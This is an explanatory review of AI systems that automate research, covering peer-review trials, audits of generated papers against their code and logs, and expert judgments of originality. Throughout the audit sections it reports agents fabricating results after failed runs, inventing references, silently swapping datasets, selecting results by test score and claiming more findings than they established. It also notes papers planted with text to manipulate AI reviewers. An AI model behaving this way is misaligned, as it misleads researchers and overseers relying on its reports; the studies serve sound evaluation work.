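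The checking matters because a similar inspection of the AI Scientist's successful paper found that its test set contained many training examples. If Intology had found such a fault, it could have chosen not to submit. Replies to reviewers can also affect whether a main conference accepts a paper. Yamada and colleagues note that the AI Scientist cannot reply to reviewers, and that their workshop had no formal stage for replies. Zochi's paper also benefited from an earlier round of review, because an ICLR workshop had already accepted a previous version and the system extended the method and experiments before the ACL submission.

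The acceptance is therefore good evidence that an AI system can supply the method and experiments for a main-conference paper, but weaker evidence that the system could get one accepted alone. Intology submitted only this paper, which it judged valuable enough to publish, and does not report how many others Zochi had written. In 2026, the ALIFE conference accepted a paper made with Sakana AI's Agentic Scientist, but people chose the question and revised the draft, so there is the same doubt about whether the system could have succeeded alone.

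### Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required each paper to have an AI system as its first author and allowed people as co-authors. Most conferences do not accept AI systems as authors. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), Bianchi, Queen and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI describe how they organised the conference. About two thirds of the submissions concerned AI and machine learning.

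The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 then scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the models' reviews. The organisers weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, 19% of the 253 scored.

The human experts saw only papers that the models had already passed, so the results cannot show how many good papers the models rejected. The models also differed greatly in severity, with average scores of 2.3 from GPT-5 and 4.2 from Gemini. On the 79 papers that people also reviewed, Gemini's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 2.7 points, compared with about one point for the other two models. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless", but its human reviewer suspected incomplete experiments or selective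 reporting of favourable results.

Some teams submitted mainly to get these AI reviews. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes a system that builds on an existing paper, explains that its team submitted to get the AI reviewers' feedback.

The conference required authors to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. In 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers, they reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage. These percentages imply that the conference accepted about 12% of such papers, compared with about 21% of the rest.

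Bianchi and colleagues took this as a sign that better papers tended to have more human involvement. The evidence for that is thin, because only about seven accepted papers were almost fully automated and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage was nearly the same among submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%). All the figures also depend on what authors chose to report.

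People were more involved in the hypotheses and experimental design than in the analysis and writing. Several authors complained that the models lacked creativity, overstated weak results and invented references. To check for invented references, the organisers used a program that searched the web for every cited title. It found at least one suspect reference in about 56% of the submissions. A failed search does not prove that a reference is invented, but the organisers concluded that the problem was widespread. They also found two papers containing text meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and accepted neither.

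Some accepted papers impressed specialists. One simulated job markets populated by language models, and an economics professor judged its results to be well supported. Its authors reported that AI had done most of the work at every stage.

### Selection, chance and negative results

The ICLR trial was the most controlled of these tests, but it involved only three papers, one of which passed. If each paper had the 70% chance of an average submission, reviewers would pass one or none of them about 22% of the time. If each had only a 10% chance, at least one would pass about 27% of the time. The result is compatible with both a system that writes ordinary workshop papers and one that rarely does. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says that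 a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%.

Critics can also object that people picked the three papers. Yamada and colleagues reply that the filtering changed the cost but not the papers. This doesn't establish how often the system writes a paper this good, and the extra cost without filtering would have been large.

Pursuing all 161 ideas at the same rate as the three chosen ones would have taken about 1,600 experimental attempts and 2,000 drafts. At the single-pass prices used earlier, this would have cost $34,000 to $42,000. Jeff Clune, one of the developers, said the successful paper cost about $140. Without the filtering, someone would also have had to find that paper among the 2,000 drafts.

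Besides filtering, people prepared the pest dataset and changed the prompt to steer some ideas towards fields such as agriculture and public health. Sakana AI says it also encouraged the system to repeat the papers' experiments several times. This work affected what the papers contained, though it did not amount to writing them.

Sakana AI says it chose a workshop on negative results for its broad scope, and defends such results as valuable because researchers otherwise publish mainly their successes. This is true of science in general, but a negative result is informative only if the experiment could have detected a positive one. A method that doesn't work and a method that is coded wrongly both produce a graph with no improvement. In "Compositional Regularization", the code applied the penalty in the wrong place and the test set mostly repeated the training set, so the experiment could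 have failed to show a benefit even if the idea was good. An automated system that writes unreliable code will produce many such failures, and reviewers at a workshop on negative results are the most likely to mistake them for findings.

Reviewers at other venues would have had the same trouble with the code, since they seldom run it. But most main-conference papers claim an improvement, and later researchers who try to use the method may discover that it doesn't work. A mistaken negative result gets less scrutiny because few people try to build on an idea that reportedly failed.

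The companies' announcements also can't be compared on a common basis. Sakana AI reported all three of its scores and how many drafts it discarded. Autoscience reported one rejection among its first four submissions, and Intology reported one success from one submission. Companies whose papers are all rejected have little reason to announce it, so published acceptances will overstate how often generated papers pass review.

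### Venue rules and the volume of machine writing

Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers. Authors who use AI must state how they used it. Openly repeating the 2025 trial at the main conference would therefore require an exemption from the organisers. Sui admits that journals and conferences usually have no reliable way to detect generated papers, so a dishonest author would face less of an obstacle.

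Bianchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that journals and conferences prohibited AI systems as co-authors, and that researchers often hid how they used AI. They recommend that journals ask researchers to report what AI contributed at each stage of the research, as Agents4Science did. Intology kept its staff as authors on Zochi's paper, with responsibility for its accuracy, and suggests naming AI systems in the acknowledgements. Sakana AI watermarks its generated papers and recommends that others do the same.

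Disclosure is hard to time. Reviewers who know beforehand that a paper was generated may judge it by its origin, but those who learn afterwards have spent time on a generated paper without agreeing to it. In the ICLR trial, reviewers knew that the workshop included generated papers and could opt out, but did not know which papers were generated. This compromise was workable for three papers but would be harder to run for thousands.

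Eliot Cowan, who heads Autoscience, told Buntz that the company sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read, and that it hoped to run hundreds of thousands of automated researchers at once. It has since raised $14 million and plans to deploy hundreds of them, according to R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*. Aaron Schein, one of the organisers of the ICLR workshop, told Scientific American that he did not think anything could be done to stop generated papers.

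Some peer reviews are also machine-written. Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* that Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-generated text, classified about 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. Such detectors make mistakes, so the exact share is uncertain. If the 21% figure is right and generated reviews were distributed randomly, about half of all papers with three reviews received at least one generated review. Acceptance at such a conference would then be weaker evidence that a paper had persuaded human specialists, unless the organisers could confirm who wrote the reviews.

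## Independent re-runs and audits of code and logs

Peer reviewers could not see the worst faults in "Compositional Regularization" because those faults were in its code. Other researchers have looked for such faults by running the systems or by comparing papers with their code and logs.

### A re-run on recommender systems

For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the template-based AI Scientist on a topic of their own, energy-efficient recommender systems. Recommender systems predict which films or products a person will like. The researchers had expected to need only a prompt, but the AI Scientist required a template, so a computer science undergraduate wrote one. The template trained a simple recommendation algorithm on MovieLens-100k, a small public dataset of film ratings. They also supplied two seed ideas and ran the AI Scientist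 with GPT-4o.

The system generated ten more ideas and labelled all 12 as novel. One was micro-batching, a well-known way of splitting training data into small portions. Another was e-fold cross-validation, a seed idea, even though Semantic Scholar, the index the system searches, listed papers under that exact name. The system had occasionally labelled an idea as known in earlier trials, but this result is still a good reason to distrust the similarly high pass rates that Lu and colleagues reported.

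Five of the 12 experiments failed because the system could not fix its own coding errors. Some of the others ran but tested nothing, including one on e-fold cross-validation. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation estimates a model's accuracy by dividing the data into k parts and training k times, each time holding back a different part for testing. The e-fold version saves energy by choosing a smaller number of parts, e. The system planned to compare e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2 throughout. It also never re-ran the k-fold baseline, partly because the scaffold's instructions made that re-run optional. In its results, e-fold appeared more accurate than k-fold, which Beel and colleagues point out is impossible because the method can only save energy.

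The seven completed experiments produced seven papers. Four contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures or a section that read "Conclusions Here". The median paper had five references, and only five of the 34 references across all seven papers dated from 2020 or later. One paper presented an algorithm as energy-efficient because training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use rose. The system did not test whether the one-second difference could be due to chance.

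The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers. Its reviews criticized the use of a single small dataset, a valid objection to a limitation that came from the template, but missed the absent sections and flawed results. The researchers also ran it on ten human-written papers, half of which had been accepted at conferences. It rejected nine and recommended one that human reviewers had rejected. GPT-4o was also harsh in the developers' own tests, so its rejections are weak evidence against a paper.

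Model fees came to $42, or $6 per paper. People spent 25 hours, about 3.5 per paper, on the template, seed ideas and checking, and another five hours on installation. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but thought the speed and price remarkable.

The study tested a model from May 2024 on one dataset, with one template, in one field. A stronger model would probably have crashed less often, and a richer template would have given it more to discover. The failure rates therefore describe one set-up in early 2025. The weak novelty check and the missing baseline depend less on the model, because the scaffold allows both.

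### Testing for four research errors

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed experiments to provoke particular errors. They tested the template-free AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, a system built to carry out a researcher's own idea. Both had to develop a classifier that decided whether a row of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The researchers had invented the puzzle and it had never been published, so the models could not have memorised it.

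The first error was choosing favourable benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods. Each system could choose four of 20 datasets, which had random names and came with the best existing score for each. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored the scores. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist named datasets in about a third of its ideas. The easiest of five difficulty levels accounted for 18% of its choices when it could not see the scores and 47% when it could. Testing a method mainly on easy datasets makes it look more accurate than it is, even if the system did not intend this.

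The second error Luo and colleagues tested for was data leakage. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that even a perfect classifier could score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels in training. The AI Scientist reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. But the researchers found from the code that in these runs and one other, it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with examples it had generated itself. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. The systems often left this out of the paper, so a reader would have believed that a score of 100% came from the real test set. The researchers found no case of training on test labels, but with only 40 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

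To test for metric misuse, the researchers defined two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one gave better results than the other. Neither system consistently reported the more favorable measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on the order of the instructions. When one measure was listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, and when the other was first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist used neither measure in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the condition, and substituted others such as its training loss. These choices seem careless rather than deliberate, but someone who had asked for a particular measure would not have received it.

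### Selection after the fact

The fourth error, selection after the fact, means trying many variants and reporting the one with the best test score. Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects and picked five candidate experiments from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates as before.

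Agent Laboratory chose the top candidate in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist changed its choices even more. The share of trials in which it chose the original top candidate fell from 82% to 31.5%, while the share for the original bottom candidate rose from zero to 49%. Real test scores seldom differ so completely from validation scores, so the experiment measures how strongly test scores affect the choice, not how much they inflate the results in an ordinary paper.

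Some arithmetic gives an idea of the possible inflation. Suppose a system tries 20 variants that are all equally good, so that their scores differ only by chance and follow a bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a single score falls below a point z standard deviations above the average. The probability that all 20 fall below that point is:

P(best of 20 is below z) = Φ(z)²⁰

This equals one half when Φ(z) is 0.966, at z = 1.82. The best score therefore has an even chance of being more than 1.82 standard deviations above the average, and its expected value is slightly higher, at 1.87.

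If 20 variants each have a true accuracy of 81.0% and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, the highest-scoring variant will score about 82.1%. If an equally good baseline is run only once, that variant will beat it in 20 cases out of 21, because each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest.

Twenty is realistic, since the template-free AI Scientist tried 12 to 21 nodes in each stage for its workshop papers. The effect may be smaller, because variants tested on the same images share some chance errors. Rerunning the best variant with new random seeds removes the luck due to the seeds, but only a fresh test set removes any advantage it got by chance from those particular images.

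### Finding errors with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how much easier these errors are to find when the logs and code are available. For each type of error, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it, so guessing would have been right half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, judged every project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

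| Error | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the files, the model found 78% of the errors, up from 47% without them. It also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, so a person would have to check each flag. The researchers had planted some of the errors, including data leakage, because they were rare in the systems' own work. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, which could explain part of the large improvement on leakage. The result for papers alone matters more because it means a reviewer of this kind has almost no chance of detecting these errors from the text.

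The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every generated paper. This would work only if the files were complete. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, built an auditing system called ReAgent and planned to test it on 188 repositories produced by AutoSOTA, an automated research system, but they could audit only 96. Of the rest, 79 had unavailable datasets or trained models, ten were missing code, and three had no report.

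ReAgent first reads the code and then runs it, because each step can miss what the other finds. Reading the code can show that a method is missing, but not that the current program produced the reported numbers. Running it can confirm a number that the program never computed, since a script that only prints "accuracy 93.1%" will give the same result on every re-run. The audit of ScientistTwo's papers likewise checked both the scores and the description of the code.

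### 117 papers by three agents

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, reviewed the same generated papers with and without their files. For this test, ResearchArena, they gave three coding agents a topic in computer science and short guidelines on doing research. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6, Codex used GPT-5.4, and the third agent, Kimi Code, ran on K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, from computer vision to operating systems. The 117 papers cost about $9 each.

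The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Papers from FARS, which cost about a hundred times as much to produce, averaged 5.06. Human submissions to ICLR 2025 averaged 5.42, after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate. By this measure, an ordinary coding agent with brief instructions writes papers about as good as the average submission to a leading conference.

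But this reviewer gives good and bad human papers similar scores. Papers that ICLR had accepted averaged 5.59 and rejected papers averaged 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. Human reviewers' scores for the same two groups differed by 1.52 points.

All three agents then reviewed every paper and had access to the code, logs and results. Two of the researchers also compared each paper with its files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
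|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, text only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradict their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fake references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The third row covers invented results and lesser faults, such as a setting in the text that differs from the one in the code. "Fake" references include real papers cited with incorrect bibliographic details. Papers had too little evidence if, for example, they used one small dataset or one random seed when the question called for several.

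The agents' error rates differ by a factor of up to 15, so a single rate for all AI-written papers would be of little use. Codex made few false statements, but many of its papers were weak research. Its error rate was low partly because it attempted less, planning an average of 5.7 experiments per paper and often calling the result a pilot study. Kimi Code planned an average of 13.2 experiments and finished in about four hours, compared with 13 hours for Claude Code, but some of its papers reported baselines that it had never run.

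The lower scores in the second row are weaker evidence than the inspection. The reviewers changed along with the information, so some of the drop may come from stricter reviewers. No comparable figure exists for human papers, whose code might also contain faults. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers would have met the standard of a leading conference, but they knew that agents had written the papers, and reviewers who did not know might have accepted a few.

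Faster hardware made no clear difference. When Codex repeated the eight topics that required GPUs on more powerful GPUs, its average score from reviews that included the files fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Yamada and colleagues found that the AI Scientist's papers scored higher when it could run more experiments, but their reviewer saw only the text. The main limit in ResearchArena seems to have been experimental design, which extra computing power does not improve.

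### What happens when an experiment fails

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gave ten machine learning tasks to Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In about 80% of cases the results were fabricated or invalid, although the prompt had forbidden fake data. Typically, the code failed and the agent made up the missing results. The test covered only ten tasks and used a model from early 2025, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

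Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, followed four attempts in more detail. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and judged the results, while Claude Code, with two 2025 models, wrote the programs and most of the text. People decided which four ideas to pursue. Three attempts failed:

- **Teamwork between unfamiliar players.** The study used the card game Hanabi. The agent kept installing a version of the game that its developers no longer maintained. Whenever something else went wrong, it blamed the newer version and switched back. Its programs shrank to what one of them called a "skeleton implementation".
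- **Planning under uncertainty.** Training was so slow that it completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. The agent responded by replacing the new method with a simpler standard one. It also chose such an easy test that the method and the baseline both avoided every failure, so the comparison could not separate them.
- **Learning to predict an environment.** The agent rewrote the baseline, an algorithm called Dreamer, and by mistake trained it on rewards that were all zero. The baseline then performed 95% below its established level, so beating it would have meant nothing.

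The fourth attempt tested a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules. The detector flagged a prompt when a model's answers to it varied more than usual, but it missed between 85% and 98% of jailbreaks. An agent then changed the research question to why the method fails and found a plausible cause. Well-trained models refuse jailbreaks in nearly the same words every time, so the detector classifies the prompts as harmless. Agents4Science accepted the paper, which also passed the organisers' check of its code.

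Changing the question was reasonable, and the finding could be useful to other researchers. But the system had already seen results close to the first new hypothesis, that the detector does worse than simpler methods on the original dataset, so the tests on a second dataset are better evidence.

The system's own checks caught some of these faults. The evaluating agent detected that the program for the second study no longer matched its name, and it rejected the third study's broken baseline. It missed meaningless outputs in the fourth, and people had to point them out. People also toned down the draft because Claude Code tended to describe its work as the first of its kind. Trehan and Chopra suspect that this tendency comes from training models to please their users. They did not test that explanation, and four attempts are too few to show how common each fault is.

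### What newer models have improved

The best models of late 2026 make fewer of the crudest errors. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on follow-up studies to 15 recent papers, in fields from quantum computing to scientific machine learning. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished research directions and the conditions a good follow-up must meet. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check that compared each paper with its files.

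*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the results by agent and found that the failures were very unevenly spread. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, passed on none. The check is strict because a paper must satisfy every one of about 18 criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 11 papers despite meeting 90% of the individual criteria.

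GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work. To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company grade 30 of the papers. It ranked the companies' agents in the same order, which suggests the lead is real. But it passed twice as many papers, so the pass rates depend heavily on the judge.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchFlow-Eval*, compare model generations more cleanly by running three OpenAI models in the same coding tool on the same task. The agents had to develop a method for decoding movements from brain recordings and establish ten specific claims about it. The overall score out of 100 rose from 45 for GPT-5.5 to 63 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 71 for GPT-6 Astra. The scores for implementing and running the experiments and for the quality of the results also rose. Four scaffolds designed for research, all using GPT-5.5, scored between 21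 and 43, below the 45 that the plain coding tool reached with the same model.

These findings are consistent with a decline in crashes and invented results since the 2025 studies, but its size is unknown because each study used different tasks and definitions of failure.

### Faults that persist

Agents still report more success than they achieve. In the first run of the brain-recording task, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each reported establishing eight of the ten claims. The judge, Claude Opus 5, found that GPT-6 Astra had established four and GPT-5.6 Sol three. Across all nine systems in the study, only 14 of 90 claims met their criteria, and a second judge counted five. Repeated attempts changed the numbers but seldom turned a failed claim into a successful one. The evidence covers only two tasks, with two runs each.

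Wrong numbers have also become harder to recognise. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the numbers that lacked proper support did appear in the files, but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in its files, but the closest match was a setting, not a result.

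A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers. The Agentic Scientist's map from claims to sources could prevent such errors, but only if a person or a reliable program confirms that each link leads to the right run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. It was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. It left most numbers uncertified, but people judged most of those to be sound, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error.

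Agents also still select results after the fact. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation called InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result on each dataset and disclosed little or nothing about the selection. A paper based on such selection can pass an integrity check because every number in it comes from a real run.

Agents can report correct numbers but explain them wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked agents to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons by the light they produce in a simulated detector. In seven of 28 runs, the agent defended a result with an explanation that its own data contradicted or did not support. Three agents, for example, measured what share of the light arrived early in each event. At a distance of ten metres the share was higher for electrons, and the agents attributed this to a sharper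 initial burst of electron light. But in their own data, about 37% of the muon light arrived within the first nanosecond, compared with 17% of the electron light. The agents' measure depended on how long each event lasted, and by 25 metres the difference had vanished.

All five agents whose prompt included a false hint about the same measurement checked the data and rejected the hint. They were less careful with their own explanations. The study is from physics, and a single researcher classified the runs, but the explanation in "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising" had a similar fault.

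## Expert judgments of originality

An agent can run working code and report correct numbers without finding anything new. The originality of its work depends on whether the idea is new to the literature, is worth testing, and holds up when tested. An idea can meet one of these criteria and fail another. In the earlier example, a penalty that discourages neurons from responding to the same inputs might be worth trying on a new kind of network even if somebody published it ten years ago. If nobody has tried a penalty, that may be because it is unlikely to work.

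Models are poor judges of whether their own ideas are new. The template-based AI Scientist checked its proposals against Semantic Scholar and still judged nearly all of them novel. When Beel and colleagues re-ran it, these included well-known techniques. Other researchers have asked human experts instead, and the experts' verdicts varied with what they read and what they were looking for.

### A blind comparison of research ideas

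Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, including 24 who did both. All the ideas were for better ways of prompting, or instructing, a language model, on seven topics such as factual accuracy and social bias.

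Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one idea to match each human idea, using the same topic and template. It retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. The first author also separately picked some of the model's ideas by hand, to estimate how good the best ones were. A language model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style. In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten human and model ideas apart were right only half the time, no better than guessing.

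The reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas | Model ideas, ranked by the model | Model ideas, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's advantage in novelty remained statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea, or each reviewer, only once. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could easily be due to chance. The small difference in overall score between the human ideas and the model's ideas that it ranked highest could also easily be due to chance.

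The researchers were probably not submitting their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed 56% of the time on whether an idea was among the best or the worst, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall scores closely followed excitement scores (a correlation of 0.85) but were almost unrelated to feasibility scores (0.10), so a proposal could score well even if it was hard to carry out.

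Of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. The share of new ideas fell as it generated more, so a longer run would have added few distinct ones.

### The same ideas carried out

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 19 written by people and 24 by the model. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them without learning its source. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and submitted their code and a paper of at least four pages. Fifty-eight experts then wrote 181 blind reviews.

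| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on each, but with only 43 projects these final differences could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the model's advantage disappeared, but weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

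The model's ideas scored lower on novelty after they were tested, even though testing an idea does not make it less new. The human ideas kept their scores, so the second group of reviewers was not simply stricter about novelty. Some of the model's original advantage probably came from how promising its proposals sounded.

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they also criticised small gains, missing baselines and high computing costs. One reviewer gave the model's "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low score because it hardly improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy. Scores before the experiments mostly predicted later scores poorly, and the model's ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to be rated among the less exciting afterwards.

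Some proposals were also too ambitious for a three-month project. Six of the model's ideas called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the outputs, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead. This change explains only a little of the decline, because the result held when Si and colleagues excluded those six ideas. Researchers working on human ideas spent more time on them, averaging 113 hours compared with 94 for the model's ideas, but reviewers rated code quality equally in both groups.

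Both studies tested a 2024 model on prompting methods, which take little compute to try. Newer models may propose better ideas, and the results may not apply to research that needs large training runs.

### Experts told to look for copying

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts to examine 50 machine-written research documents, assume that each contained copied ideas, and search for the sources. Forty of the documents came from the system that Si and colleagues built for their 2024 study, in which reviewers had rated its ideas as more novel than human ones. The other ten were published examples from that study and from Lu and colleagues' report on the AI Scientist.

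The experts scored each document from 1 to 5 on how closely its method matched earlier work. A 5 meant a one-to-one match with an existing method, and a 4 meant significant borrowing from existing work. Gupta and Pruthi counted both as plagiarism, which here means reusing a method without credit, even unintentionally and in entirely new words. They asked the source papers' authors to confirm each match. Confirmed cases made up 24% of the documents, or 36% with the unconfirmed ones included. In the published version, Gupta and Pruthi add that a further 32% overlapped partly with earlier work and that few were completely original.

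A peer reviewer objected that telling experts to presume plagiarism would bias them towards finding it. Gupta and Pruthi compared the instruction to asking programmers to look for bugs, which helps them find more bugs, each of which can still be checked. This is a good defence of the confirmed cases, although the researchers who wrote the source papers may have been quick to recognise their own work.

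The same referee pointed out that the study had no human-written documents for comparison. Gupta and Pruthi responded by searching existing reviews of 990 human papers for complaints of similar overlap, and found rates between 0.8% and 6.3%, depending on the conference. Those reviewers had not been looking for copying, while the experts in the study often spent more than an hour on one document. The rate for human papers could be much higher under an equally determined search.

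The sample may also have raised the figure. Before the main study, Gupta had examined the ten published examples and scored six of them 4 or 5. If the source authors confirmed all six, only six of the other 40 documents (15%) were confirmed cases.

The AI Scientist's developers replied that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. Nobody can rule this out without a proper comparison with human authors. But the reply concerns missing credit more than missing novelty, since a method that matches an earlier one step by step is not new, whether a human or an AI left out the citation.

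### Why a search misses a reworded method

To detect a copied idea, a program has to find the likely source and then compare the two methods. Gupta and Pruthi tested these steps separately and concluded that finding the source was the main difficulty. They also had a language model plagiarise ideas deliberately, and existing tools did not detect these adequately. The tools included Turnitin, a commercial service that looks for matching text, and OpenScholar, which retrieves research papers and answers questions about them.

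The penalty example shows how a search can fail. Suppose a model proposes "diversity pressure between units", and an older paper describes the same formula as "decorrelating activations". A search for the model's phrase will mostly return papers that use similar words, perhaps about diversity in datasets. The older paper may not appear among the top ten results. Even if it does, its abstract may mention only better accuracy on unseen images, with the formula appearing later in the methods section. A model that reads the ten abstracts will find no overlap and classify its idea as new.

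A specialist who has used the older method could recognise its formula under any name. Language models are good at rewording and often invent names for their methods, which makes keyword searches less useful. For example, one of the documents that Gupta and Pruthi examined presented an existing method as a "resonance graph". Searching full texts with several descriptions of the same procedure would help, but finding no match can't prove that an idea is new.

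### A research community of 936 agents

Thirty-five laboratories let 936 agents work as a research community for twelve weeks in late 2026. The company alphaXiv, which runs a website for discussing papers, led the study and released it as a preprint on 19 November. Maier (2026) explains in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that people supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics and left the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. The agents posted 936 studies with code and data, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. Most of the experiments used language models small enough for other agents to check the results by running the code.

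Maier reports that 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publishing. In a community that gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

Agents' criticism was much more useful when they ran the code. Agents that read only a paper's text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the corrected text mentioned the limitation. An agent acting as guest editor then turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Criticisms that the referees had called major overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. In another case, an agent checked its own submission and found that the benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment.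 Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, the result was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

The agents were less careful about what their results meant. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed, although a small experiment can easily miss a real one.

The agents produced few new ideas. Their largest topic was continual learning, teaching a network new tasks without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared 125 agent studies on this topic with 166 human papers from leading conferences in 2025 and 2026.

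| | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built and offered no solution. Such a diagnosis can be new to the literature, but it gives other researchers less to build on.

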